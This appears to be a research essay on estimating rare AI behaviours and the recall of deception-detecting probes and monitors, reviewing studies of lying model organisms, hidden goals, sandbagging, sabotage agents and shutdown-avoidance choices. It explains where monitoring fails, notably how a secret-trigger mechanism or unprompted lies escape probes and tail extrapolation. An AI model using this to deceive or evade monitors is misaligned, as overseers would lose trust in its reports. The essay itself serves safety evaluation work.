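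Without a good explanation, such an estimator can do far worse than sampling. *Competing with sampling* describes a network that outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that someone checks. Sampling would estimate the average output as 1. If the explanation suggests only that the average is zero, ARC's kind of estimator would add up the hundred known outputs and treat the rest as averaging zero, which gives 100 divided by the number of possible inputs. ARC wants this behaviour because a deceptive model could behave well on every input a tester checks. But if the explanation leaves out the part of a network that causes a catastrophe, the estimate may miss the catastrophe.

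Progress on trained networks has been limited, though ARC reported some in 2025 on two-layer MLPs. In a later post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag." *Returning to ARC*, a post by the executive director, still names finding such explanations and using them to detect misalignment as the main focus for the following six months.

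The Gaussian inputs are another restriction, since the weights don't determine which prompts people write. The ARC researcher proposes learning the input distribution from samples and calculating only what the network does with it. The researcher's reason is that training may have shaped a model to look good to its overseers, while nobody has optimised the world's data to fool them. ARC has done little concrete work on this.

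### Extrapolating from the worst cases

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tests a much simpler approach on full-sized language models. It starts with a query's elicitation probability, the probability that a randomly sampled answer to the query shows the target behaviour. This probability can distinguish queries that get the same result in a single test. For example, two queries may both get a refusal when tried once, even though one has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer and the other has a one-in-a-trillion chance.

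They convert each elicitation probability p into a score by taking logarithms twice:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p but can take any value, so extending a trend in the scores never leads to a probability above 100%.

| Elicitation probability | Score |
|---|---|
| One in a trillion | −3.3 |
| One in a million | −2.6 |
| 1% | −1.5 |
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 99% | 4.6 |

The next step relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three kinds of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of cases above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow this pattern, arguing without proof by analogy with the scaling laws that relate a language model's error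 to the amount of training. They then fit a line to the ten highest scores in an evaluation set and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

For example, suppose the line puts the highest score among 900 test queries at −2, an elicitation probability of 0.06%, and that queries become ten times rarer with each additional point of score. Among 90,000 deployment queries, the highest score should then be about two points higher, at 0, an elicitation probability of 37%. We could therefore predict, from a test in which every query looked fairly safe, that some query in deployment would often elicit the behavior.

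Ten points don't determine a line very well, though. If the tail is straight, a slope estimated from ten scores has a typical error of about 30%, so the forecast in the example could easily be anywhere from 15% to 59%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured the probability that Claude models would give a specific harmful answer, word for word. They could calculate this exactly from the models' token probabilities, however small it was. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

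Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, a figure that partly reflects evaluation sets with only 100 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually quite accurate but occasionally very wrong, and it gives no margin of error to help identify which forecasts are wrong.

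Fitting a line to only the highest scores worked better than fitting a normal distribution to all of them, which is similar to what GLD does with logit margins. The normal distribution's forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. The gap was wider in another test, when the methods had to predict how many queries would exceed a level that almost none had reached in the evaluation set. The line was off by a factor of about 6 on average, and the normal distribution by a factor of about 4,500.

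A word-for-word match is a narrow definition of harm, so Jones and colleagues also sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But the lowest nonzero rate measurable with 100 answers is 1%, so this version needs queries that have already produced the behaviour. They suggest measuring lower rates with importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues do with steered proposals.

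In another test, closer to misalignment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under many system prompts (standing instructions from a developer). The target behaviour was choosing a bad option, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. In evaluation sets where no system prompt had made the bad option more likely than not, forecasts of its highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for forecasts based on the normal distribution. The advantage is small here, and a multiple-choice answer may not reflect what a model would do as an agent.

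In all these tests, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and the larger set was at most 900 times the size of the smaller. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they haven't tested this.

### Fitting the tail of a probe's scores

A linear probe gives each input a continuous score, so a tester could fit the tail of those scores the same way, without the double logarithm. The calculations below use invented numbers to show what could go wrong.

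Suppose that one input in 100,000 scores above 5 and one in a million scores above 6, and the tester wants to know what fraction score above 9. A straight line on a log scale drops by a factor of ten for each point, so it gives one in a billion. If the tail gets steeper as a Gaussian's does, the answer is about 8 in 100 billion. If it flattens like a power law, the answer is about 6 in a billion. All three curves fit the data at 5 and 6 equally well, but their estimates at 9 differ by a factor of about 70. Jones and colleagues could check their choice of curve against a larger set of queries, but a tester extrapolating past the largest sample they can collect has no way to do this.

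Interpreting the scores is a bigger problem. If the state is rarer than one in a million, the highest scores among a million ordinary inputs probably belong to harmless ones, such as a crime novel or an essay about lying. The line then describes how strongly harmless text activates the probe. That is useful for estimating the false-positive rate at a very strict threshold, but it provides little evidence about how often the model is deceptive.

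### A separate mechanism

Suppose the model also contains a mechanism that switches on for one input in 100 million and raises the probe's score to 12. At a threshold of 11, the straight line gives a rate of one in 100 billion, but the true rate is one in 100 million, 1,000 times higher. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the mechanism would switch on about 25 times daily.

Fitting a better curve to the scores would not help, because a random sample of a million inputs has a 99% chance of including none that switch the mechanism on. In that case, the scores are exactly what they would be if the mechanism didn't exist. Any statistical test based on these scores can therefore report the mechanism at most one percentage point more often when it exists than when it doesn't.

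This doesn't contradict extreme value theory, which describes what happens as samples become very large. In this example, a sample would need well over 100 million inputs before its highest scores reflected the mechanism. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to capture how the extreme tail behaves.

The objection is weaker if the mechanism switches on gradually. In the earlier example, a model is triggered by five correct details of future news, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. If a probe's score rises by one point for each correct detail, a million inputs would give about 5,000 scores of one and 10 scores of two. Extending a straight line through those two points on a log scale gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ for all five. The true value is 10⁻¹⁵, so the estimate is 80 times too high, which is a fairly small error for an extrapolation over ten orders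 of magnitude. Jailbreaks may be similar, since a query that gets a harmful answer once in a thousand tries probably works in much the same way as one that gets it half the time. The method fails for a model that checks for a secret code, or for a hash that starts with 30 zeros, because a partial match doesn't raise the score.

QLD and GLD have the same weakness because they also rely on activations from ordinary prompts. Calculation from the weights could in principle avoid it, since the weights that implement the mechanism are part of the network even if no tested input has activated the mechanism. But cumulant propagation currently treats the weights as random, so it would miss a mechanism that depends on a precise combination of many neurons unless someone supplied the advice to track that combination.

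## Estimating how many rare cases a detector catches

The methods so far estimate how often an event occurs. A detector's recall is a ratio of two such frequencies:

R = P(the state is present and the detector flags it) / P(the state is present)

Both probabilities are computed under the reference distribution, so recall depends on that distribution as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of false statements but 10% of misleading omissions. Its recall is 82% if nine tenths of the cases it should catch are false statements and the rest are omissions, and 18% if the proportions are reversed.

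Every true case is either caught or missed, so recall also equals caught / (caught + missed). A detector that caught 1,000 cases has a recall of 91% if it missed 100, 50% if it missed 1,000, and 9% if it missed 10,000. The caught cases are all among the flagged inputs, which are often few enough for a tester to label a good share of them. The missed cases could be anywhere among the unflagged inputs, so most of the difficulty is in counting them.

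### A weighted estimate of recall

Let p(x) be the probability of an input x under the reference distribution, and q(x) its probability under the proposal. D(x) is 1 if the detector flags x and 0 if it doesn't, and y(x) is 1 if x is a true case and 0 if it isn't. The tester draws n inputs from q, labels them, and gives each an importance weight w = p(x)/q(x). The estimate is

R̂ = Σ w y D / Σ w y

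The numerator is the total weight of the true cases the detector flagged, and the denominator is the total weight of all true cases.

The inputs often come from a fixed pool, such as a month of recorded transcripts. Every transcript in the pool has the same p(x), so the tester doesn't need a formula for how likely a user is to type a given prompt. But the tester can only find true cases that are in the pool. If the pool contains ten true cases and the detector catches eight, the interval is still the roughly 44% to 97% calculated earlier, even if every transcript is labeled correctly.

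To find the variance, subtract R from the estimate:

R̂ − R = Σ w y (D − R) / Σ w y

Each term in the numerator averages zero over draws from q, because P(present and flagged) − R × P(present) = 0. The denominator is close to nπ for large n, where π is the prevalence, P(present). So

variance of R̂ ≈ E[w² y (D − R)²] / (nπ²)

where E is the average over draws from q. Sawade (2013), in *Active Evaluation of Predictive Models*, proves that the estimate approaches a normal distribution with this variance if the weights are bounded. A ratio estimate is also slightly biased, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the random error.

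With naive sampling, every weight is 1, so the formula reduces to R(1 − R)/(nπ). Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) get the same result in *Needle in a Haystack*. The earlier figure of 62 million labels also comes from this formula.

### Which inputs to label

A tester has to choose the inputs before knowing their labels. Let c(x) be the chance that x is a true case, given what the tester knows about it. The variance is then proportional to

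Σ p(x)² c(x) (D(x) − R)² / q(x)

Write a(x) for p(x) √c(x) |D(x) − R|, so that each term is a²/q. At the minimum, moving a little sampling probability from one input to another can't reduce the sum. This means that a²/q² must be the same for every input, and so q is proportional to a:

best q(x) ∝ p(x) × √c(x) × |D(x) − R|

*Active Estimation of F-Measures* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2010) derives the general version of this rule for F-measures, a family of scores that combine precision and recall.

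The last factor is 1 − R for flagged inputs and R for unflagged ones. At 90% recall these are 0.1 and 0.9, so an unflagged input should be sampled at nine times the rate of an equally suspicious flagged one, because one more missed case changes recall nine times as much as one more caught case.

Because of the square root, the sampling rate rises more slowly than the probability that an input is a true case. In the example of 10 million inputs, with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, a flagged input is about 400 times as likely to be a true case as an unflagged one. The square root reduces this ratio to 20, and the rule's last factor divides it by four, so flagged inputs should be sampled at only five times the rate of unflagged ones. There are 99 times as many unflagged inputs, so about 95% of the labels should go to them.

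That rule alone saves very little. The table shows how many labels a tester would need to estimate recall to within 10 percentage points in this example, with an unlimited supply of inputs. It assumes that inputs within each group are equally suspicious. The shortlist is the 0.1% of unflagged inputs that another signal ranks as most suspicious.

| How the tester chooses what to label | Labels needed |
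|---|---|
| At random | 62 million |
| Best split between flagged and unflagged inputs | 54 million |
| Best split, with a shortlist that holds 90% of the misses | 7.6 million |
| Best split, with a shortlist that holds 99% of the misses | 1.6 million |

Even the best split of labels between flagged and unflagged inputs barely reduces the labeling needed, because the misses are spread across the unflagged 99% of inputs. To reduce it substantially, the tester needs a way to tell which unflagged inputs are suspicious. Even with a shortlist that contains 99% of the misses, the tester still needs over a million labels, most of them for inputs outside the shortlist, to estimate the last 1%. In every row, the tester also has to collect and screen at least 62 million inputs, because a smaller collection would contain too few true cases.

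### When the sample contains no misses

For a more manageable example, suppose a detector flags 10,000 of 10 million transcripts, and the tester labels random samples of both groups.

| | Transcripts | Labelled | True cases found | True cases in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | about 1,000 |
| Unflagged | 9,990,000 | 5,000 | 0 | between 0 and about 6,000 |

The 6,000 is 3/5,000 of 9.99 million, by the rule of three. Recall ranges from 100% with no misses to 14% (1,000/7,000) with 6,000. The number of caught cases is also uncertain, at roughly 770 to 1,290, but this only moves the lower limit on recall between 11% and 18%. To show that recall is at least 80%, the tester would have to rule out more than 250 misses, which would mean labeling about 120,000 unflagged inputs and finding no true cases.

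The simple estimate, which scales up each sample, is unreliable here. It gives 100% if the sample contains no misses, 33% if it contains one, and 20% if it contains two, with no values in between. If the true recall is 80%, the estimate is 100% about 88% of the time and averages 92%. A single harmless transcript wrongly labelled as a true case would also lower the estimate from 100% to 33%.

Lawyers face this problem in electronic discovery, where software searches a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) warns that a small sample of the unretrieved documents may contain nothing relevant and give a false impression of perfect recall. People who evaluate their own search therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small. In one of Webber's examples, the software retrieves 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, and the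 tester labels 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents. True recall is 25%, but the average estimate is 31%.

Confidence intervals can also be inaccurate. The usual method assumes that the estimate is normally distributed. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, 95% intervals computed this way contained the true recall only 86% of the time. One team in a 2009 evaluation of legal search had an estimated recall of 78%, for which the usual method gives an interval from 49% to 107%.

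The method Webber recommends starts from a weak prior guess about the share of relevant documents in each group and updates it with the labels. It then simulates many plausible pairs of caught and missed counts, calculates recall for each, and reports the middle 95% of the results. In the legal simulations, its intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time on average, and their mean width was 28 percentage points. In the example of 10 million transcripts, the interval runs from roughly 16% to nearly 100%. The median simulated recall depends heavily on the prior because the sample contains no misses. It is about 69% with the recommended prior and about 42% with a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely beforehand.

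Webber also compared ways of dividing 5,000 labels between the retrieved documents and the rest. Giving 20% to the retrieved documents was close to the best choice across a range of recall and precision levels, though it makes precision harder to estimate.

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors who advertise a "margin of error of ±5%" when they mean that they drew a random sample of 385 documents. That margin applies to estimates of a proportion of all documents, but recall is estimated from only the relevant ones. If 3% of the documents are relevant, the sample contains about 12 relevant ones, and the margin for an estimated recall of 80% is about ±23 percentage points.

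### How the detector's own score hides its misses

The best sampling density depends on c(x), the chance that input x is a true case, which the tester doesn't know. A tester who uses the detector's score in place of c(x) will rarely sample the worst misses, because those are the true cases that the detector scored far too low. The score is still a natural choice, since it is meant to estimate c(x) and is already available for every input.

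In the earlier example, false statements make up a tenth of the true cases and omissions the rest. Suppose the detector catches 90% of the false statements, scores the other 10% just below its threshold, and gives every omission the same low score as harmless text. Its true recall is then 9%. If the tester samples mainly from high-scoring inputs, nearly all the true cases in the sample will be false statements, including a few that scored just below the threshold, and the estimate will be close to 90%. This estimate will look credible because the sample includes some of the detector's errors.

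Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, deliberately accept some of this bias. They estimate the F-score of image classifiers for categories that make up at most 0.1% of the images. Their method alternates between labelling a batch of images and using the labels to convert the classifier's scores into probabilities. With 100 labels, their estimates had a standard error of about 0.07. To save labels, they sample only from the highest-scoring images and widen this range with each batch. They acknowledge that this may undersample the classifier's misses, but found that it reduced the overall error.

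For the 10 million transcripts, the rule from Poms and colleagues would start with the 60,000 that scored highest and expand to 180,000 by the fifth batch, when the tester would have labelled about 300. The other 98% would have no chance of being selected. Excluding them is reasonable if the misses are mostly borderline cases, as they often are for photographs of a rare bird, but it would be a poor choice for omissions that score like harmless text. Converting the scores to probabilities doesn't help either, because the conversion assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of being a true case. They also provide a formula to estimate the variance from a single run, but it uses only the labelled images, so a kind of miss that the sample never includes can't affect the estimate.

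### What the guarantees cover

Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, address the problem of inputs with no chance of selection. They evaluated software that decides whether records in two databases refer to the same thing, such as a product sold by two shops. Their method, OASIS, groups record pairs by the software's score, estimates the share of true matches in each group, and updates these estimates and the sampling density after every label. The best density may give zero probability to a group that seems to contain no matches, so OASIS always takes a fixed fraction of its draws from the reference distribution. They proved that its estimates of precision, recall and F-measures then converge to the true values as the number of labels grows. In a test with about 3,000 non-matches for every match, OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods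 for the same accuracy.

The estimate can take a long time to converge if the score is uninformative about the misses. Suppose the 10 million transcripts include 1,000 low-scoring misses, so true recall is 50%, and a tenth of the labels go to random transcripts. The tester will need about 100,000 labels on average to find the first of these misses, and until then the estimate will probably be close to 100%.

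*Needle in a Haystack* strengthens the guarantee by showing that the error is approximately normal for large samples if the proposal covers every relevant input and the weights don't vary too much. The tester can then compute a confidence interval. Marchant and Rubinstein tested this on a pool of about 54,000 product pairs with about 50 true matches. With 5,000 labels, their estimates of how precision and recall change with the threshold were close to the true values. A random sample of that size would contain only about five matches, and they call the resulting curves "essentially useless". But the rarest class in their tests made up about one pair in 3,400, and none of the tests included misses that scored the same as ordinary cases.

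*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) instead uses weights that make the estimate of a model's average error exactly unbiased for any number of labels, even if the tester chooses each new input using the labels so far. Recall is a ratio, so this guarantee doesn't cover it directly. A tester could get an unbiased estimate of the number of misses, however, by counting an error of 1 for each unflagged true case and 0 for everything else. As in the two-route example, an unbiased estimate can still be far too low in most runs.

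Prediction-powered inference combines a few trusted labels with a model's predictions for a much larger set of inputs. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating decision policies, writes the estimate of an average as

average prediction over the unlabelled inputs + average of (label − prediction) over the labelled inputs

The second term corrects for the model's errors. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proves that its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions, though better predictions give narrower intervals. If the predictions are poor, the original intervals can be wider than ones based on the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adapting to the quality of the predictions.

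For rare misses, though, the labelled sample may be too small to reveal the language model's errors. Suppose the model reads all the unflagged transcripts in the example and marks 400 as true cases, and that experts who label 5,000 random ones agree with it every time. The correction and its estimated variance are then both zero, so an interval based on a normal approximation would put the number of misses at 400 and recall at 71%, with no margin of error. But by the rule of three, the model could have missed up to about 6,000 true cases. The normal approximation requires a large sample, and 5,000 labels is a small one for errors that may occur once in several thousand transcripts.

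### Adding an independent signal

Kossen and colleagues choose inputs using a surrogate, a separate model that predicts the labels. They advise against using the tested model as its own surrogate, because it could "never disagree" with itself. A surrogate from a different model family makes different mistakes. For instance, they found that random forests (collections of decision trees) can help evaluate neural networks. For a probe on activations, the surrogate could be a language model that compares the agent's report with the record of its actions. User complaints are another possible source of suspicious transcripts.

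Suppose such a signal selects 2,000 of the 10 million transcripts, and labelling them all reveals 400 true cases, of which the detector had flagged 300. The detector therefore missed at least 100 cases. Since it caught about 1,000 in total, its recall is at most about 91%. This limit holds as long as the labels and the count of caught cases are right, even if the signal isn't very good or isn't independent of the detector.

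If the signal is independent of the detector, meaning it is equally likely to find a true case whether or not the detector flagged it, the 400 cases are a fair sample for measuring recall, and the estimate is 300/400, or 75%. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Real signals are unlikely to be fully independent. A blatant lie is probably easy for both the probe and the language model to detect, and a subtle omission hard for both. They then catch more of the same cases than independent signals would, which makes the estimate of recall too high. Two probes trained on the same staged lies would probably overlap even more, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either has high recall. The main gap is still the cases that neither signal can detect, and the lower limit on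 recall depends on a random sample of the transcripts that neither selected.

### A high AUROC with low recall

Developers report AUROC more often than recall at a fixed threshold. AUROC is recall averaged over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so recall at false-positive rates below 1% gets only 1% of the weight. A detector that catches no cases at false-positive rates below 2.1% and all of them at higher rates has an AUROC of 0.979.

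The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* has the same AUROC, and its recall tripled from 18.9% to 56.8% when the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 2%. A small error in setting the threshold would therefore change its recall a lot. At a 5% false-positive rate, the probe caught all 37 cases, but by the rule of three it could still miss up to about 8% of such cases.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a combined detector that fires if any of three probes crosses its threshold. The other two probes detect concealment, where an agent leaves out something it should have disclosed, and equivocation, where it uses evasive wording. The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% of the true cases at a 2% false-positive rate and 74.4% at 5%. The test set had 39 true cases, two more than in the single-probe test. At 5%, the combined detector missed ten, so at least eight of these must have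 been falsifications that the single probe caught at the same nominal false-positive rate. The likely reason is that each probe needs a stricter threshold to keep the combined false-positive rate at 5%.

The test provides almost no evidence about recall on other kinds of deception, because only two of its cases weren't falsifications. All its transcripts came from Gemini models, whose deceptive reports were mostly falsifications. Concealment accounted for 14 of the 58 cases that the judge could classify for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 5 of 9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The probe's recall on these two models' deceptive reports could therefore be quite different, even if it worked equally well on text from every model.

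*Telling FIBS* has some of the strongest recent results for probes. Its best probes are more complex than linear ones. One is a small transformer that reads activations from several layers and many tokens. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. The transformer probe caught 94% of the lies at a 3% false-positive rate, with an AUROC of 0.995. In another test, agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task worked through 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a sabotage benchmark. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 at identifying steps taken after the side task began, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored only the agents' actions. A detector with an AUROC of 0.987 could still catch none of these steps at false-positive rates below 1.3%, although this is unlikely.

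These figures come from models that researchers trained or instructed to misbehave. *Telling FIBS* notes that some production systems already use probes, but no developer appears to have published an estimate of a production probe's recall. To estimate it, a developer would need to label a very large random sample of unflagged conversations. An upper limit on recall would take much less work, since it needs only the misses that other monitors or users have already found.

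## What counts as a true case of deception

Estimating recall requires a judge who can tell which inputs are true cases. An expert can usually identify a rare bird from a photograph, but deception is harder to judge. People mean several different things by the word, and the meanings that matter most for safety involve a model's beliefs and goals, which nobody can observe directly.

### Four meanings

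- A false statement is one that doesn't match the facts.
- A deceptive output misleads its reader about something the model had the information to get right.
- An intention to deceive exists if the model produces an output *because of* the false belief it will cause.
- A plan to deceive is an intention that the model forms in advance and carries through several steps.

A false statement is not deceptive if it is an honest mistake, as when a model names last year's champion because its training data stop there. An output can also deceive mainly through what it leaves out. In one example from *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a curator asks a museum's AI assistant whether the collection is ready for a gala. The assistant has been told that a prized Ming vase is probably counterfeit, but it replies that all is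 going smoothly and talks about a new Chippendale desk.

Intention is harder to determine. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale for it from research on animals. A stick insect's body fools predators, but the insect can't do otherwise. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs to make the opponent believe something false, and Smith and colleagues want a detector to find this kind of deception. They think a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog.

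A model can also intend to deceive without having planned to. In a widely used test, a model acting as a trading bot receives an illegal tip, and its boss later asks whether it traded on inside information. If the model makes up a denial only when asked, it had no plan to deceive when it made the trade, so a detector reading its activations from that moment should not fire.

### Why behaviour doesn't settle the label

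Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet show that a deception detector works, because that would take examples people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Developers can measure flattery by observing a model's behaviour and train it away, but a strategic deceiver might behave well whenever someone was measuring.

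We usually infer what an animal believes from what it does and what it wants. If a dog wants food and ignores a covered bowl, it probably doesn't know that the bowl contains food. We can infer this because we have a good idea of what dogs want. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, so many combinations can explain the same output. A chatbot also does little except talk, so if it contradicts itself, there may be no separate action to show which statement it believed.

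Anyone who builds a test set faces three problems. One is distinguishing a deceptive strategy from a habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. The model may have been hiding its reasons, or it may only have acquired a habit of describing some people harshly.

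Role-play is another ambiguous case. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and has to tell the President whether they are secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it wrote the scene as fiction, describing a ramrod-straight posture and a steady voice. This would count as dishonest under MASK. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model took the prompt as a writing exercise, it may have had no intention to deceive for a detector to find.

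The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. By contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always worked when the role came from MASK. Gemini may therefore have been sincere when it falsely claimed to be Qwen.

Better experiments can help with all of this. A dog that keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it is probably acting from habit. Similarly, a tester can change what a model has reason to believe about its reader and see whether the lie changes. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists four sources of evidence about a model's goals: varying its incentives, reading its written reasoning, checking its actions against its stated intentions, and examining its internal representations. The last can't provide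 independent labels for testing a probe, because a probe also examines internal representations. Smith and colleagues don't consider the difficulties insurmountable, and they are fairly optimistic about studying agents, whose actions can contradict what they say.

### Changing the target

One reply is to look for statements that the model believes are false, rather than for intention. *Telling FIBS* takes this approach and accepts any of three kinds of evidence for a belief. The conversation may clearly establish the fact, for example through a tool result. The model may give a different answer once the tester removes some pressure to lie. Or the model may have needed the belief to do well in training.

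This makes labelling much easier, but it excludes misleading statements that are true, so the museum assistant might not count as deceptive. Role-play also remains a problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even when the user asked it to play a flat-earther. They reason that users see the same false content either way. That definition is sensible for a falsehood filter, but someone looking for scheming models would count most of these role-play cases as false alarms.

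Another way to label deception is to use the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When the model writes that it intends to mislead, the label is usually clear. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intention, so recall measured against these labels covers only deception that a person could have found by reading the reasoning.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses models' written reasoning to build a more careful test. Researchers often study lying with "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these and found limited evidence that most of the models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 of their own. One reasons that its user is female, uses feminine endings when it translates the user's words into French, and denies knowing the user's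 gender when asked. Cooney and colleagues kept only the answers where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

Three detectors that don't read the reasoning had a median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest cases left unflagged) between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies the model was prompted to tell. On the trained lies, their accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the test favoured it by including only lies with visible signs in the reasoning.

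Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the method is circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method has caught. They conclude that current detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several, but can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, such as a claim that there is at least a 95% chance the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

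*Telling FIBS* reports better results on the same models. Its transformer probe had an AUROC above 0.90 for four of the seven hidden behaviours, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models that hide a belief about the user's gender. For the model that secretly underperforms at maths, the AUROC was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the underperformance. The FIBS researchers think that without this reminder the model may not have believed it had the goal, in which case its denial wasn't a lie. That is plausible, but it makes the results hard to interpret, because a low score can mean either a bad detector or a bad label. The researchers also tried a simpler method, which asks the model whether it lied and compares how likely it is to admit or deny it. This did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908.

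Another of their models promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers but not to free users, and it denies having this goal to both. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. If the model believes it has this goal only when it is talking to an enterprise customer, the probe is working well. If it believes this whoever it is talking to, its denials to free users are also lies, and the probe misses 98% of them.

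### Lies that nobody asked for

An induced case is one that researchers produce by instruction, training or steering. Most test sets consist largely of induced cases because unprompted ones are rare. A study by Hollinsworth and colleagues, presented in July 2026, included both kinds. It used scenarios like the museum's, in which someone asks an assistant about awkward information it has. Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, wrote truthful and deceptive answers. Most of the deceptive answers followed an added instruction to deceive, but 271 of 2,979 from the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 from the larger one did not.

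Across all these cases combined, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on the smaller model and 0.98 on the larger. Hollinsworth and colleagues then compared each deceptive answer with the truthful answer to the same scenario. For prompted deception, the deceptive answer scored higher 90 to 100% of the time. The table gives the figures for unprompted deception; chance is 50%.

| Model | Probe trained on the model's own answers | Probe trained on answers from elsewhere |
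|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 61% | 54% |
| 70 billion parameters | 72% | 53% |

At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's unprompted lies and 2% of the larger model's.

This would barely show in the overall AUROC, which is an average over the true cases, because only 4% of the larger model's true cases were unprompted. A probe that was perfect on the prompted cases and no better than chance on the unprompted ones would still have an overall AUROC of 0.98. For the smaller model, where 9% were unprompted, it would be 0.95.

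Hollinsworth and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. Some may not have been lies. In one scenario, a religious leader asks a shipping assistant how safe the donation shipments are, and an audit has found that explosive devices got through. The answer labelled deceptive disclosed this in almost the same words as the truthful one, and the probe gave both answers a score of 0.09. The labels also depended on the judge's instructions. A language model judged the reply about the Ming vase truthful under one set of instructions and deceptive under another, and a human also judged it deceptive. So the 9% and 2% reflect some mixture of missed lies and wrong labels, and they probably understate how well the probe would do on clear-cut unprompted lies.

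If a detector catches 95% of prompted cases of deception and 20% of unprompted ones, and 4% of the cases in a test are unprompted, its overall recall on that test is 92%.

| | True cases | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 960 | 912 | 95% |
| Unprompted | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

The measured recall is 92%. In deployment, if nobody instructs the model to deceive, every case is unprompted and recall is 20%.

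A tester who knows which cases are unprompted can correct for this by giving them more weight. The estimate then falls to 20%, though it rests on 40 cases and has a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 35%. This correction is impossible if the test contains no unprompted cases, because reweighting can't make up for a kind of case that is absent (the support condition from importance sampling again). The 40 cases here may also be missing some kinds of unprompted deception. If they are all evasive chatbot answers, no weighting will show how the detector would do on an agent hiding sabotage.

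### Do probes transfer between kinds of deception?

The missing cases would matter less if a probe trained on one kind of deception worked on the others. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 linear probes to see what affects how well probes transfer. Each probe learned from true and false factual statements that the model processed under two different instructions, such as "Pretend you are an honest person" and "Pretend you are a deceptive person". They varied the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance on Gemma 2 9B, and for 71.0% in a repeat of the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. No other factor accounted for more than 6%.

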